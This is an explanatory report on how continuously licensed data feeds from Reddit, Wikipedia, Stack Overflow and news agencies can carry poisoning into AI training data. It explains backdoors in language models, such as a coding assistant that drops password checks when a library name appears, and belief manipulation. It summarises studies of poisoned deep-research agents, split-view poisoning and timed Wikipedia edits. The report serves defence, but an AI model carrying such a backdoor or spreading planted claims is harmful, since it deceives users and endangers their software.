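# Defending continuously ingested licensed data feeds against poisoning and manipulation

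## What is a licensed data feed, and who can write into it?

A licensed data feed is a continuing, paid delivery of content from a platform or publisher (the licensor) to a company that trains AI models on it (the developer). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text. Over the past few years, discussion forums, question-and-answer sites, news publishers and the foundation behind Wikipedia have all sold developers a steady supply of it. A licence can permit the developer to copy the text, but it doesn't establish whether the text is true, or who wrote it and why. On many of these platforms, anyone with an account can contribute text.

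Developers can also get text from web crawls and one-off datasets. In a web crawl, the developer's own software copies public pages, usually with no contract, and the developer then has to strip out the menus and adverts. A one-off dataset is a finished file that the developer receives once and can inspect for as long as it likes. The developer can also record a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) to confirm later that nobody has altered the file. A feed is about as fresh as a crawl and about as tidy as a dataset, since it usually arrives as structured records, each with the text, an identifier, a time and an account name. But new records keep arriving, and a developer can't tell what they will contain by checking the earlier ones.

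These routes overlap. When Google agreed in 2024 to license content from the discussion site Reddit, it said the deal did not change its use of publicly crawlable pages (quoted in BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts*). The same post can therefore reach Google through both the feed and a crawl, and a check on the feed covers only the licensed copy.

### One post, from forum to model

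Suppose someone writes on a home-repair forum that a certain brand of water heater leaks after two years. Developers publish little about their pipelines, so the steps here follow common practice rather than any particular company's.

1. The person signs in and submits the text. The platform assigns it an identifier and a time, and in most cases shows it to readers straight away.
2. Automatic filters look for known spam, and moderators remove what they or their readers notice. Much of this happens after publication, sometimes hours after, sometimes never.
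3. The platform passes the post to the developer through a programming interface (an API, a channel through which one program requests data from another). A streaming interface can do this within seconds, while a bulk file waits for its next edition.
4. The developer stores a copy. That copy stays as it was on arrival unless a later message reports an edit or a deletion, and the developer's software acts on the message.
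5. Filtering software drops duplicates, fragments, private details and anything that an automatic quality score marks as junk. The water-heater post is fluent and on topic, so it passes, true or not.
6. The developer mixes the feed with crawled pages, books and computer code, and decides how much weight each source gets. If it repeats a source it trusts, a licensed post counts for more than the same sentence on an unknown blog.
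7. The developer trains a model on the mixture.

Step 7 has two stages. The first, pretraining, is long training on general text, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next word. From the water-heater post, the model learns a little about how people describe leaks and about that brand. The second stage, post-training, is shorter and makes the model a usable assistant or agent. For instance, the developer might train it on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of responding with more questions. A forum feed can supply text for both stages, including post-training, because a question with a well-liked reply is already close to the format needed.

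### The deals that are public

Reddit's feed is the best documented. The site consists of many communities, called subreddits, which volunteers moderate. Neither Google nor Reddit disclosed the terms of their February 2024 agreement, but Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google* relayed reports from Bloomberg and Reuters of about $60 million a year, and CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) gives the same figure. Google receives the content through Reddit's Data API, which it described as supplying "real-time, structured" content that Google could display, train on and otherwise use. The statement that BetaNews quotes also mentions "enhanced signals" that would help Google understand the content, but doesn't list them. The public record doesn't establish whether these signals include moderators' removals, which would let Google see something of step 2, or only vote counts,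 which would not.

The terms of Reddit's agreement with OpenAI, made later in 2024, are less clear. The companies gave no price and did not mention training data when they announced the deal, as The Verge Today noted at the time. But Quartz (2026) describes it as a licence to train on Reddit's content, and The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says Reddit's contracts cover both training and display in products such as ChatGPT. The two later accounts agree, which is decent evidence that OpenAI may train on the feed, though neither quotes the contract.

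The licences that Reddit disclosed in 2024 were worth $203 million in total, according to The Keyword. In its accounts for 2025, Reddit reported $143.7 million still to earn from contracts of more than a year, most of it from content licensing. Reddit had sought a more lucrative agreement with Google, but it announced no new licence with its results for the second quarter of 2026, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

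Reddit is closing the free routes to reading its content in bulk, though a person still needs only an account to post there. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit planned to end its RSS feeds, which let software check a page for new items without logging in, on November 13, 2026, and public access to the Data API in March 2027. Only partners with written agreements are exempt. Reddit also planned to start testing a login-only mode in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). In an interview with Axios, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave the scraping of its data by bots as one of three reasons for that change. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds two of the three believable but doesn't name the one in doubt. Reddit may have begun restricting access much earlier.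 Antitrust counterclaims against it allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two smaller search engines lost access on July 1, 2024, according to *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026).

Wikipedia's arrangement is unusual because anyone can reuse its text for free under an open licence. Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, pay for delivery. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) describes three interfaces they can choose from: one returns the latest version of a requested article, one offers each language edition as a downloadable file updated hourly, and one streams edits as they happen. The January announcement named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms.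 MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* observed that it gave no financial details. The announcement promotes Wikipedia both as training data and as material for live lookup, but doesn't say which partners use it for which purpose.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, sells access to its data through OverflowAPI, and OpenAI became a customer in 2024. The announcement covered both improving OpenAI's models and showing Stack Overflow's answers in ChatGPT, but gave no price. Some contributors tried to delete their own posts in response, and the site suspended people for it, according to The Verge Today. Contributors may therefore have less control over whether their posts stay in the feed than strangers have over what goes in. Even less is public about news publishers' deals. Fortune (2024) cites a reported $10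 million a year that OpenAI pays Business Insider to use its articles as training data, but gives no details on how or how often the articles are delivered.

### Who can write into a feed

Some feeds are much easier than others for a hostile outsider to write into. Posting on Reddit or Stack Overflow requires an account, which costs almost nothing. Wikipedia is even more open, since visitors can edit most articles without registering. On these platforms, the obstacle comes after the text is posted, when other users vote it down, revert it or report it.

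Some platforms, or parts of them, accept text only from vetted contributors. Examples include outside columns on news sites and Wikipedia's protected articles, which only established accounts can edit. An attacker has to earn that status over weeks or months, or take over an account that already has it. This is slower, but text from such an account draws less suspicion.

A newspaper's own articles come from paid staff. An outsider who wants to alter one must deceive a reporter or break into the publishing system, for example with a stolen password. Far fewer people can do this than can open a forum account. But a successful alteration is more useful to the attacker, because developers have good reason to trust that a respected publisher's articles haven't been tampered with and may inspect them less.

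These groups describe individual records better than whole companies. A publisher's delivery might include reader comments under each article, or syndicated pieces, and a developer that classed the entire feed as staff-written would be wrong about a good part of it. Before deciding how far to trust a feed, a developer needs to know who can write the text in each field.

### Poisoning, backdoors and belief manipulation

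Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a seller of pipe sealant might post dozens of fake repair stories in the hope that future chatbots will recommend the product. A plumber who gives wrong advice in good faith is not poisoning the data, because poisoning requires intent. However, the model may still learn the mistake, and a defence designed to detect malice will miss it.

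The sealant scheme is belief manipulation, a kind of poisoning that shifts what a model says about a subject however the user phrases the question. Anyone who asks about leaking pipes may get the slanted answer, so the effect is easier to find by chance, although the answer may look like an ordinary opinion.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the model's input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole context. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs except when a request contains the name of one obscure software library, which triggers it to leave out the password check. A developer could run thousands of ordinary tests and see nothing wrong, because none of them happens to contain that name.

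Researchers measure these attacks with two numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens or documents that the attacker supplied, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If 100 of a million training documents are the attacker's posts, the poisoning rate is 0.01%. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker intended. If 80 of 100 prompts containing the library's name produce a program without a password check, the attack success rate is 80%.

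### Training on a post and looking it up

A chatbot can use the water-heater post without being trained on it. In retrieval, the system searches for relevant pages when a user asks a question and copies passages from them into the model's input. The model uses those passages to write an answer, and its weights don't change. If the forum deletes the post and the system has no stored copy, the next search won't find it and the claim will drop out of the answers. The answer often links to the page, so a user can see where the claim came from.

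Training on the post leaves no such link, so deleting the original afterwards doesn't change the model. The post slightly changes the weights, along with everything else in the training mixture, and any effect appears when the developer releases the model, perhaps months later.

The difference between retrieval and training matters here because much of the public evidence on manipulated chatbots concerns retrieval. If someone plants a false claim on a web page and a chatbot repeats it two days later with a link, this shows that the search component found the page, but almost nothing about whether training on the page would have changed the model. To test that, an investigator has to switch search off, use a model whose training data is recent enough to include the page, and ideally compare it with a model that was not trained on the page. Very few outsiders can make that comparison. Licensing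 deals can make the two effects even harder to separate. Google's agreement with Reddit covers display and training through the same interface, so one planted post could affect answers through both retrieval and training, at different times.

### Moderation that the developer neither runs nor sees

When outsiders can write into a feed, the main defence before delivery is moderation, in which the developer plays no part. Reddit relies heavily on volunteers to moderate. During the 2023 dispute over charges for the Data API, Fortune (2023) quoted a warning that without them the site would probably carry more spam and misinformation. Many of these volunteers use automated tools that read the site through the public Data API. Public access ends in March 2027, so the tools have to move to Reddit's own developer platform. Rijo reports that about 14,000 apps of all kinds had registered by early October.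 If some moderation bots don't survive the move, more hostile posts will stay up. Google and OpenAI, whose written agreements should continue regardless, would still receive the feed, with no obvious sign that moderation had weakened.

Moderation also serves readers and advertisers before it serves the developers who license the data. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Reddit earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from "other" revenue, which includes licensing. Reddit therefore has strong reasons to remove posts that drive away readers and advertisers, but a polite, false post about water heaters doesn't do that. Any promise Reddit makes to paying developers about such posts would be in its contracts, which are not public. Its Public Content Policy does reserve bulk access for parties that accept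 its rules, and the announcement that Social Media Today quotes refers to users' removal requests, but those requests only deal with content that somebody has already noticed.

Organised campaigns to plant content exploit the fact that no single party has all the evidence. A volunteer moderator sees one community, where a single dull post looks harmless. The developer has the text from all the communities and could notice the same claim in thirty of them, but it probably lacks the login records that would link the accounts. Reddit has those records but cannot see what the developer's model learned.

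## Who is trying to manipulate these platforms, and has it worked?

Marketers, activists, state propagandists and criminals plant content on platforms that sell data feeds, or on similar sites. Some have changed what chatbots tell users, mostly through live search. There is less evidence that planted text has changed a model through training, and that evidence comes from the open web.

### Marketers

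People now ask chatbots which mattress or supplement to buy, so companies want the answers to name their brands. Marketers call efforts to achieve this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Some of it is harmless, such as rewriting a company's own website to make it easier for software to read. The threat to data feeds comes from accounts that post on other people's platforms and hide who is paying them.

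Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped one such business in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor and noted which accounts published them. Those accounts had promoted other clients too, so the researchers searched three publishing platforms for those clients' names. They kept the accounts that seemed to work together, for instance by posting about the same obscure brand within a day of each other. They analysed 1,985 accounts, which had published 466,357 apparent paid articles, mostly for ordinary consumer goods. In one case, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles for a single bicycle brand. On Bilibili, one of the three platforms, the median account had nine followers, so the articles were evidently not meant for the accounts' own readers.

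The researchers then put the shopping questions that these articles target to nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting any page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages must be genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time, which is high for minor brands, against 68% for the leading brands in the same categories. However, the clients that published most did not appear in more answers, and some clients had independent coverage. The study shows that the assistants cited the network's articles, but it can't show how many recommendations the articles caused.

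The network also changed its writing when the practice became a scandal. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights programme in China used ranked "best of" lists as its examples of the practice. Such rankings fell from half of the network's main Bilibili output in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept its rankings until September, then dropped most of them within days. Many of the replacements were "corrections" that complained about misleading AI rankings before giving the brand's "real" position. A filter trained on the old lists would probably have missed these corrections, even though many came from accounts that had posted the rankings a month earlier. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend examining accounts and platforms as well as text, which a developer can do only if its feed identifies the accounts.

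Reddit attracts similar businesses. In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described firms that advertise brand placements on Reddit as a way to change AI search results. The moderators of r/biohackers, a community for people who experiment on their own health, had banned all discussion of peptides because sellers had flooded the community with fake posts. One moderator described a user who asked for advice about cholesterol, collected replies, and then edited the post to add a link to an app. The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post. Anyone who checked the first version, including a developer with a streaming feed, would have found no link.

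### The Cornell experiment

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*) at Cornell Tech tested how little text such a marketer would need to influence deep-research agents, which run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. They gave three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription or where to find good Mexican food near Austin.

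The agents relied heavily on sites that users write. Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms supplied 17–19% of the citations in their reports, compared with 12.1% for Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research on the same questions. On one topic, a single user-written page came up for 48% of the questions, the highest share in the paper. An attacker who adds to one popular page can therefore reach people who word their questions quite differently. 404 Media overstated this finding when it reported that such agents cite user-written sites in roughly half of all queries.

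The researchers only simulated the attack, because they considered it unethical to put false text on the live web. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and, whenever a chosen page was among them, added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to that page's snippet, which was normally about 25 words long. The chosen page came up in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent. The invented brand appeared in 22–37% of all reports and in 38–51% of reports from runs where the page came up.

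Some agents read whole pages instead of snippets, which should dilute a planted sentence. So the researchers also added a longer passage, about 130 words, to the end of full Reddit threads. The passage made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they still named the brand in 30–53% of the runs where they saw it. Results varied widely by topic. STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company every time it saw the planted text, but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency.

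This experiment tests retrieval, not training, because the weights of GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the reports, didn't change. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how long a real comment would survive moderation, and they couldn't attack the commercial agents. But after they released a draft, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit said people were already trying this kind of manipulation. The researchers then ran another 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

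The results do matter indirectly for training. If a comment can earn money through live search, marketers will keep posting such comments, and a licensed feed will deliver the ones that moderators miss. A marketer can therefore put promotional text into a training set without having thought about training.

### Activists and angry contributors

Some activists want to make AI models worse. The Poison Fountain project, which started in January 2026, says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project gives website owners links to corrupted training data, which they can hide in their pages for web crawlers to collect. The data includes code with logic errors and other bugs. An unnamed insider told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, but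 the public evidence for this is that person's word.

Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain damaged a model. Landymore notes that it isn't clear how many sites will join or how easily AI companies can filter the material out. The method relies on crawlers following hidden links, so it wouldn't affect a developer that relied on licensed APIs to deliver forum posts as records. A supporter could still reach that developer by pasting the same faulty code into a forum answer.

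The Reddit community r/poison is on a platform that does license its data. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). In its best-known success, posts there led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to show users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. The error apparently no longer appears. AdNews wrote that the model had absorbed the story, but retrieval is the likelier explanation for a claim about such a recent date.

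Reddit took no action against the community, on the grounds that it is "clearly satire". That is reasonable for human readers, since the same post said the vice president, born in 2001, had died at the age of 205, but software that prepares training data may not recognize the satire. Developers can easily exclude a community that announces its purpose, as long as the feed labels each post with its subreddit. A member who tells a less outlandish lie in an ordinary forum is much harder to catch. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements to its detection had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed.

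Stack Overflow's protesters in 2024 were a different kind of threat, because they were established contributors. Some tried to delete their posts after the OpenAI deal. Others edited old posts to insert bugs, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, and one user recommended making posts "subtly wrong". Angry contributors couldn't simply withdraw their best work, because the site's terms give it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to users' posts, and it doesn't let them delete questions that have accepted answers and many upvotes.

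Such an edit could be unusually hard to filter because the account has years of good answers and the sabotaged answer may keep the votes that the correct version earned. Neither company has said whether any such edits reached OpenAI, so the protest shows that users had a motive and a method, but not that they affected a model.

### State propaganda

The best-known attempt to influence AI systems on behalf of a state comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites in several languages, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model whose developers tried to keep Russian propaganda out of its training data. The network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into AI systems than to attract human readers. Researchers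 call this tactic LLM grooming.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The report also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

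*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study that tested four chatbots in April 2025, found far less. The researchers repeatedly asked the chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the story. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blamed data voids, topics on which a search finds little except bad sources. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They acknowledged that their own sample was small.

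The two explanations may not compete. Reliable outlets seldom report that a battle did not take place, so a propagandist who invents one also creates the data void. The Global Disinformation Index tested such cases in October 2026 and reported the results in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers included caveats, but among those that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%.

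In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) took a much wider sample, putting 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five leading models and collecting nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question came from a piece of propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. The choice of questions explains much of the gap between these audits. Chatbots rarely repeat Kremlin claims when asked about the war in general, but often do when asked about an event that only Kremlin-aligned sites report.

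Even among Russian sources, the Pravda network may be a small part of the problem. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. Only 1% of those citations were to Pravda sites, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain the pattern. The citations also didn't increase as the election approached, and the researchers attributed them mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

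All these audits examined finished answers, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of retrieval. The best evidence on training concerns Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) examined the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

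Next, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model, further on the scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. Commercial models could also complete 3–10% of the distinctive state media phrases tested, so they had probably seen this material in training. When nine people compared commercial models' answers without knowing the original language, they rated the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to Waight and colleagues' companion site.

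The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, commercial models described the governments of countries with less press freedom more favorably in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5.

Waight and colleagues concede that no single piece of this evidence is decisive. They can't see commercial models' training data, and people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons. They also think the influence has so far been unintentional, since governments wrote this material to persuade people. Still, the combined evidence makes a good case that ordinary training on the web has shifted deployed models' output about politics, which would count as belief manipulation if somebody had done it on purpose.

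Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a list of banned websites would have missed most of them. This matters especially for developers that buy feeds. *TildeOpen LLM* reports excluding the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. Excluding the sites removes the original articles but not copies that forum users paste into posts.

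### Criminals

Criminals have used Stack Overflow to spread malicious software. TechRadar's *Watch out — those helpful Stack Overflow users might actually be malware-spreading criminals* describes cases that the security company Sonatype found. When programmers asked for help with a bug, new accounts told them to install a package (ready-made code) from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. The package stole passwords, browser cookies and stored card details. These packages usually had names similar to those of popular ones, so a hurried reader might not notice the difference.

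The targets were human programmers, and the report gives no sign that the attackers had AI in mind. But such answers could end up in post-training data, and a coding assistant that learned the recommendation could pass it on to people who had never visited Stack Overflow. PyPI can take down a malicious package within days or weeks, but a model may not reach users for months, so the package might be gone by then. An attacker who wanted to profit through training would need a package that looked harmless for much longer.

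Sonatype's cases were also fairly easy to recognise. The accounts and packages were only days old, and some of the answers had nothing to do with the question. A developer could automatically check the age of a package through PyPI, and the age of an account if its feed included each account's creation date.

### Has anyone altered a deployed model through a licensed feed?

None of these cases shows that anyone has altered a deployed model through a licensed training feed. As of early December 2026 there seems to be no well-known public example, though a little-publicised one could exist. The marketing and r/poison cases concern live search, and the Chinese state-media study concerns training on the open web. Laboratory experiments have changed models by poisoning their training data, but these experiments show only what could happen to a feed.

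The lack of a public case is reassuring only for attacks that somebody would probably have noticed. Somebody would probably notice a crude false claim about a famous person, because millions of people use these models and journalists are keen to report such mistakes. A backdoor could go unnoticed because the attacker has every reason to keep the trigger secret. Belief manipulation on a minor subject, such as a slight preference for one brand of pipe sealant, could also go unnoticed.

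Developers are in the best position to find such a case, but they disclose little. A company that discovered hostile posts in a feed might quietly remove them and retrain, because an announcement would embarrass both the company and the platform and might show other attackers what works. Outsiders who suspected poisoning would also struggle to prove that the text came through the licensed feed, because the developer may have collected the same post through a crawl.

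Few people may have tried, which would be a more comforting explanation for part of the silence. A marketer who targets live search can see the result within days and adjust the next post, while one who targets training must wait months without knowing whether the post survived filtering, and may never learn whether it had any effect. Most people with something to sell will therefore choose search. This reasoning applies less to a patient attacker trying to plant a backdoor, who might not mind waiting a year.

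Reddit's move behind a login could make the question easier to investigate. If fewer posts are openly available, a distinctive passage that appears only on Reddit can serve as a tracer. An investigator could switch search off and test whether a model can complete the passage, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from state media. If it can, that would suggest the passage came through the licensed feed, unless somebody had copied it elsewhere or scraped it. Showing that the passage had changed the model's behaviour would still require a comparison with a model trained without it.

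## How does a hostile post get from a platform into a training set?

An attacker can post openly from many accounts, change a post after someone has checked it, time a post so that it is collected before moderators remove it, take over a trusted account, or break into the platform. Compared with a web crawl, a licensed feed makes some of these routes easier and others harder. How well they work depends largely on whether the developer receives later edits and deletions and acts on them before training.

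### Posting from many accounts

The simplest route needs no special timing or access. The attacker opens accounts, writes posts that look ordinary, and waits. A web crawl may miss these posts, because a crawler visits only some pages, and the software that strips out menus and adverts may strip out the comments too. A licensed feed removes most of this uncertainty because the platform delivers each post as a clean record. The attacker can also learn from the publicity around licensing deals which platforms are worth the effort.

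The feed can also help the defender if it includes account names and posting times, which Tang and colleagues used to identify the Chinese marketing network. But the feed makes this route easier for the attacker unless the developer examines that data.

### Changing content after the check

In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes content after someone has reviewed it, so the trainer receives something different from what the reviewer saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack and frontrunning, and demonstrated split-view poisoning on large collections of captioned images.

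Many of these collections store only captions and web addresses, not the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the compilers looked at them. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy an expired domain and put new pictures at the old addresses.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Even a new dataset could be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

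To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server only returned an error message. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found none. They tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. When they swapped 1,000 pictures for each target, the resulting model mislabeled the chosen image for 60% of the targets.

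The conference committee that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had been missing them. That seems a fair description of the field at the time, since the maintainers of six of the datasets responded to the research by adding cryptographic hashes, which are checksums that are very hard to forge. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check these hashes.

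Checking hashes also discards many harmless pictures, which helps explain why the check remained optional. Of the 3.3 million pictures in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures, so a strict check rejects far more harmless changes than hostile ones.

A licensed feed makes this attack harder because the licensor sends the text itself, not an address where the text used to be. If the developer trains on the same copy it checked, nobody outside can swap the text. But a swap is possible again if the developer reviews a sample and later fetches the newest version of everything. The Reddit user who collected advice about cholesterol and then added a link to an app would get past that kind of review. The same risk returns if the developer follows links inside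 posts to collect more material, since the domains behind those links can expire.

### Posting just before the copy is made

Frontrunning exploits the delay between a hostile edit and its removal. In the edits that Carlini and colleagues examined, from January 2021 to June 2022, Wikipedia's volunteers made about half of their reversions within five minutes. But developers usually train on Wikipedia's official snapshots instead of the live site, and a snapshot keeps each article as it was when copied. A false sentence present at that moment can stay in the snapshot permanently, even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later.

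In 2022, an outsider could predict the ten-minute window in which Wikimedia would copy a given English Wikipedia article. Wikimedia copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published the progress of each run. Several programs shared the work, and each went through its block of articles in numerical order at a steady pace. Each article was therefore copied at about the same point in every run, so one copied seven hours into one run would be copied about seven hours into the next.

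Most of these predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. Roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour, so an attacker could post a little early and the edit would still have a fair chance of reaching the snapshot. From these two measurements, the researchers estimated that someone who made one well-timed edit to every English article could have got the edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of them. Across the other languages they analysed, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tended to be more exposed because their snapshots finish sooner and are more predictable.

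The 6.5% measures the opportunity and doesn't predict what a real attacker would achieve. Wikipedia would block an account that tried to edit millions of articles, as the paper acknowledges, and the researchers made no edits themselves. But the estimate may be too low for an attacker targeting only a few articles, because it assumes only one attempt at each.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues had suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while moderators reviewed it. In January 2026, Wikimedia introduced a new export format and dropped the mid-month snapshot, which gives attackers fewer dates to aim for, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on its public engineering tracker. The ticket doesn't mention random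 order or a holding period, and the change left the older system producing its popular file of current articles. The Wikimedia Foundation now recommends the new exports on its *Wikimedia Downloads* page. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurements on them, so the 6.5% figure may no longer hold.

A paid feed can be safer or more exposed than the public snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise lets customers refresh their bulk files on a schedule they control, which an outsider can't look up. But its stream of edits sends customers even an edit that a volunteer reverts a minute later, so an attacker doesn't have to time the edit.

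The stream also carries the reversion. A developer that applies it ends up with the clean article, while one that saves every version as a separate training document keeps the vandalism. The same is true of deleted forum posts. If the developer processes deletions, the attacker's best hope is to post just before the developer freezes its data for training, but outsiders rarely know that date in advance. A crawler doesn't receive these messages, so its copy stays the same until it revisits the page.

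### Taking over a trusted account

An attacker can also use an account that already has a good reputation, for example by stealing an administrator's password or buying an old account with years of good answers.

An accident at Wikimedia in March 2026 showed how quickly trusted accounts can spread harmful content. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) reports that the foundation's staff were reviewing small programs that users had written to customise the site when one employee accidentally ran a malicious script that had apparently been there for years. The script ran with the employee's privileges and spread to other accounts with advanced permissions. These accounts began posting "closing the project" in Russian on page after page of Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate their work.

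Wikimedia blocked editing on all its sites for about an hour while staff reverted the changes by hand. It didn't have to restore the database from a backup, so nobody lost earlier edits. The foundation said it had no reason to think that an outsider was actively attacking. The script was crude, and anyone looking at the list of recent changes could see the damage. A script that changed one figure in each of a few hundred articles, under the names of respected administrators, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

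A feed can make a stolen account more useful, depending on how the developer uses reputation. A crawler often collects a page without a reliable record of who wrote which part, so the account's reputation has little effect after moderation. A feed can supply the account's age and score. If the developer gives extra weight to posts from established users, the thief's posts get that weight too. But the same records would let the developer notice when an account that has discussed boilers for nine years suddenly starts recommending cryptocurrencies.

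### Breaking into the publisher

Two break-ins at European news agencies in 2024 show why it matters which system an intruder reaches. News agencies have long sold continuous feeds to newspapers and broadcasters, and a feed to an AI developer works much the same way.

On April 23, someone got into the publishing account of a public website run by the Czech agency CTK and posted invented stories, including one about a plot to kill Slovakia's president-elect. CTK (2024) said the service it sends to clients was not affected, and The Record's *Hackers publish fake story about Ukrainians attempting to assassinate Slovak president* also reported that the story didn't go out to clients. A crawler that visited the website that morning could have collected the fake story, but a developer with a licensed feed would not have received it.

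Five weeks later, the Polish Press Agency (PAP) carried a false dispatch announcing that Poland would call up 200,000 people and send them to Ukraine. Notes from Poland's *Fake Polish press agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the dispatch appeared at 2 p.m. and again at 2.20, and that PAP withdrew it both times. The first version stayed up for eight minutes, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization*. Polish officials blamed Russian hackers.

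This time the intruder had reached the agency's own service. PAP's statement describes both reports as released there, and Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024) also places the item on the website and in the service. A customer with a live feed could have received the dispatch within seconds, under PAP's name, while a crawler would have had to visit during the few minutes it was up.

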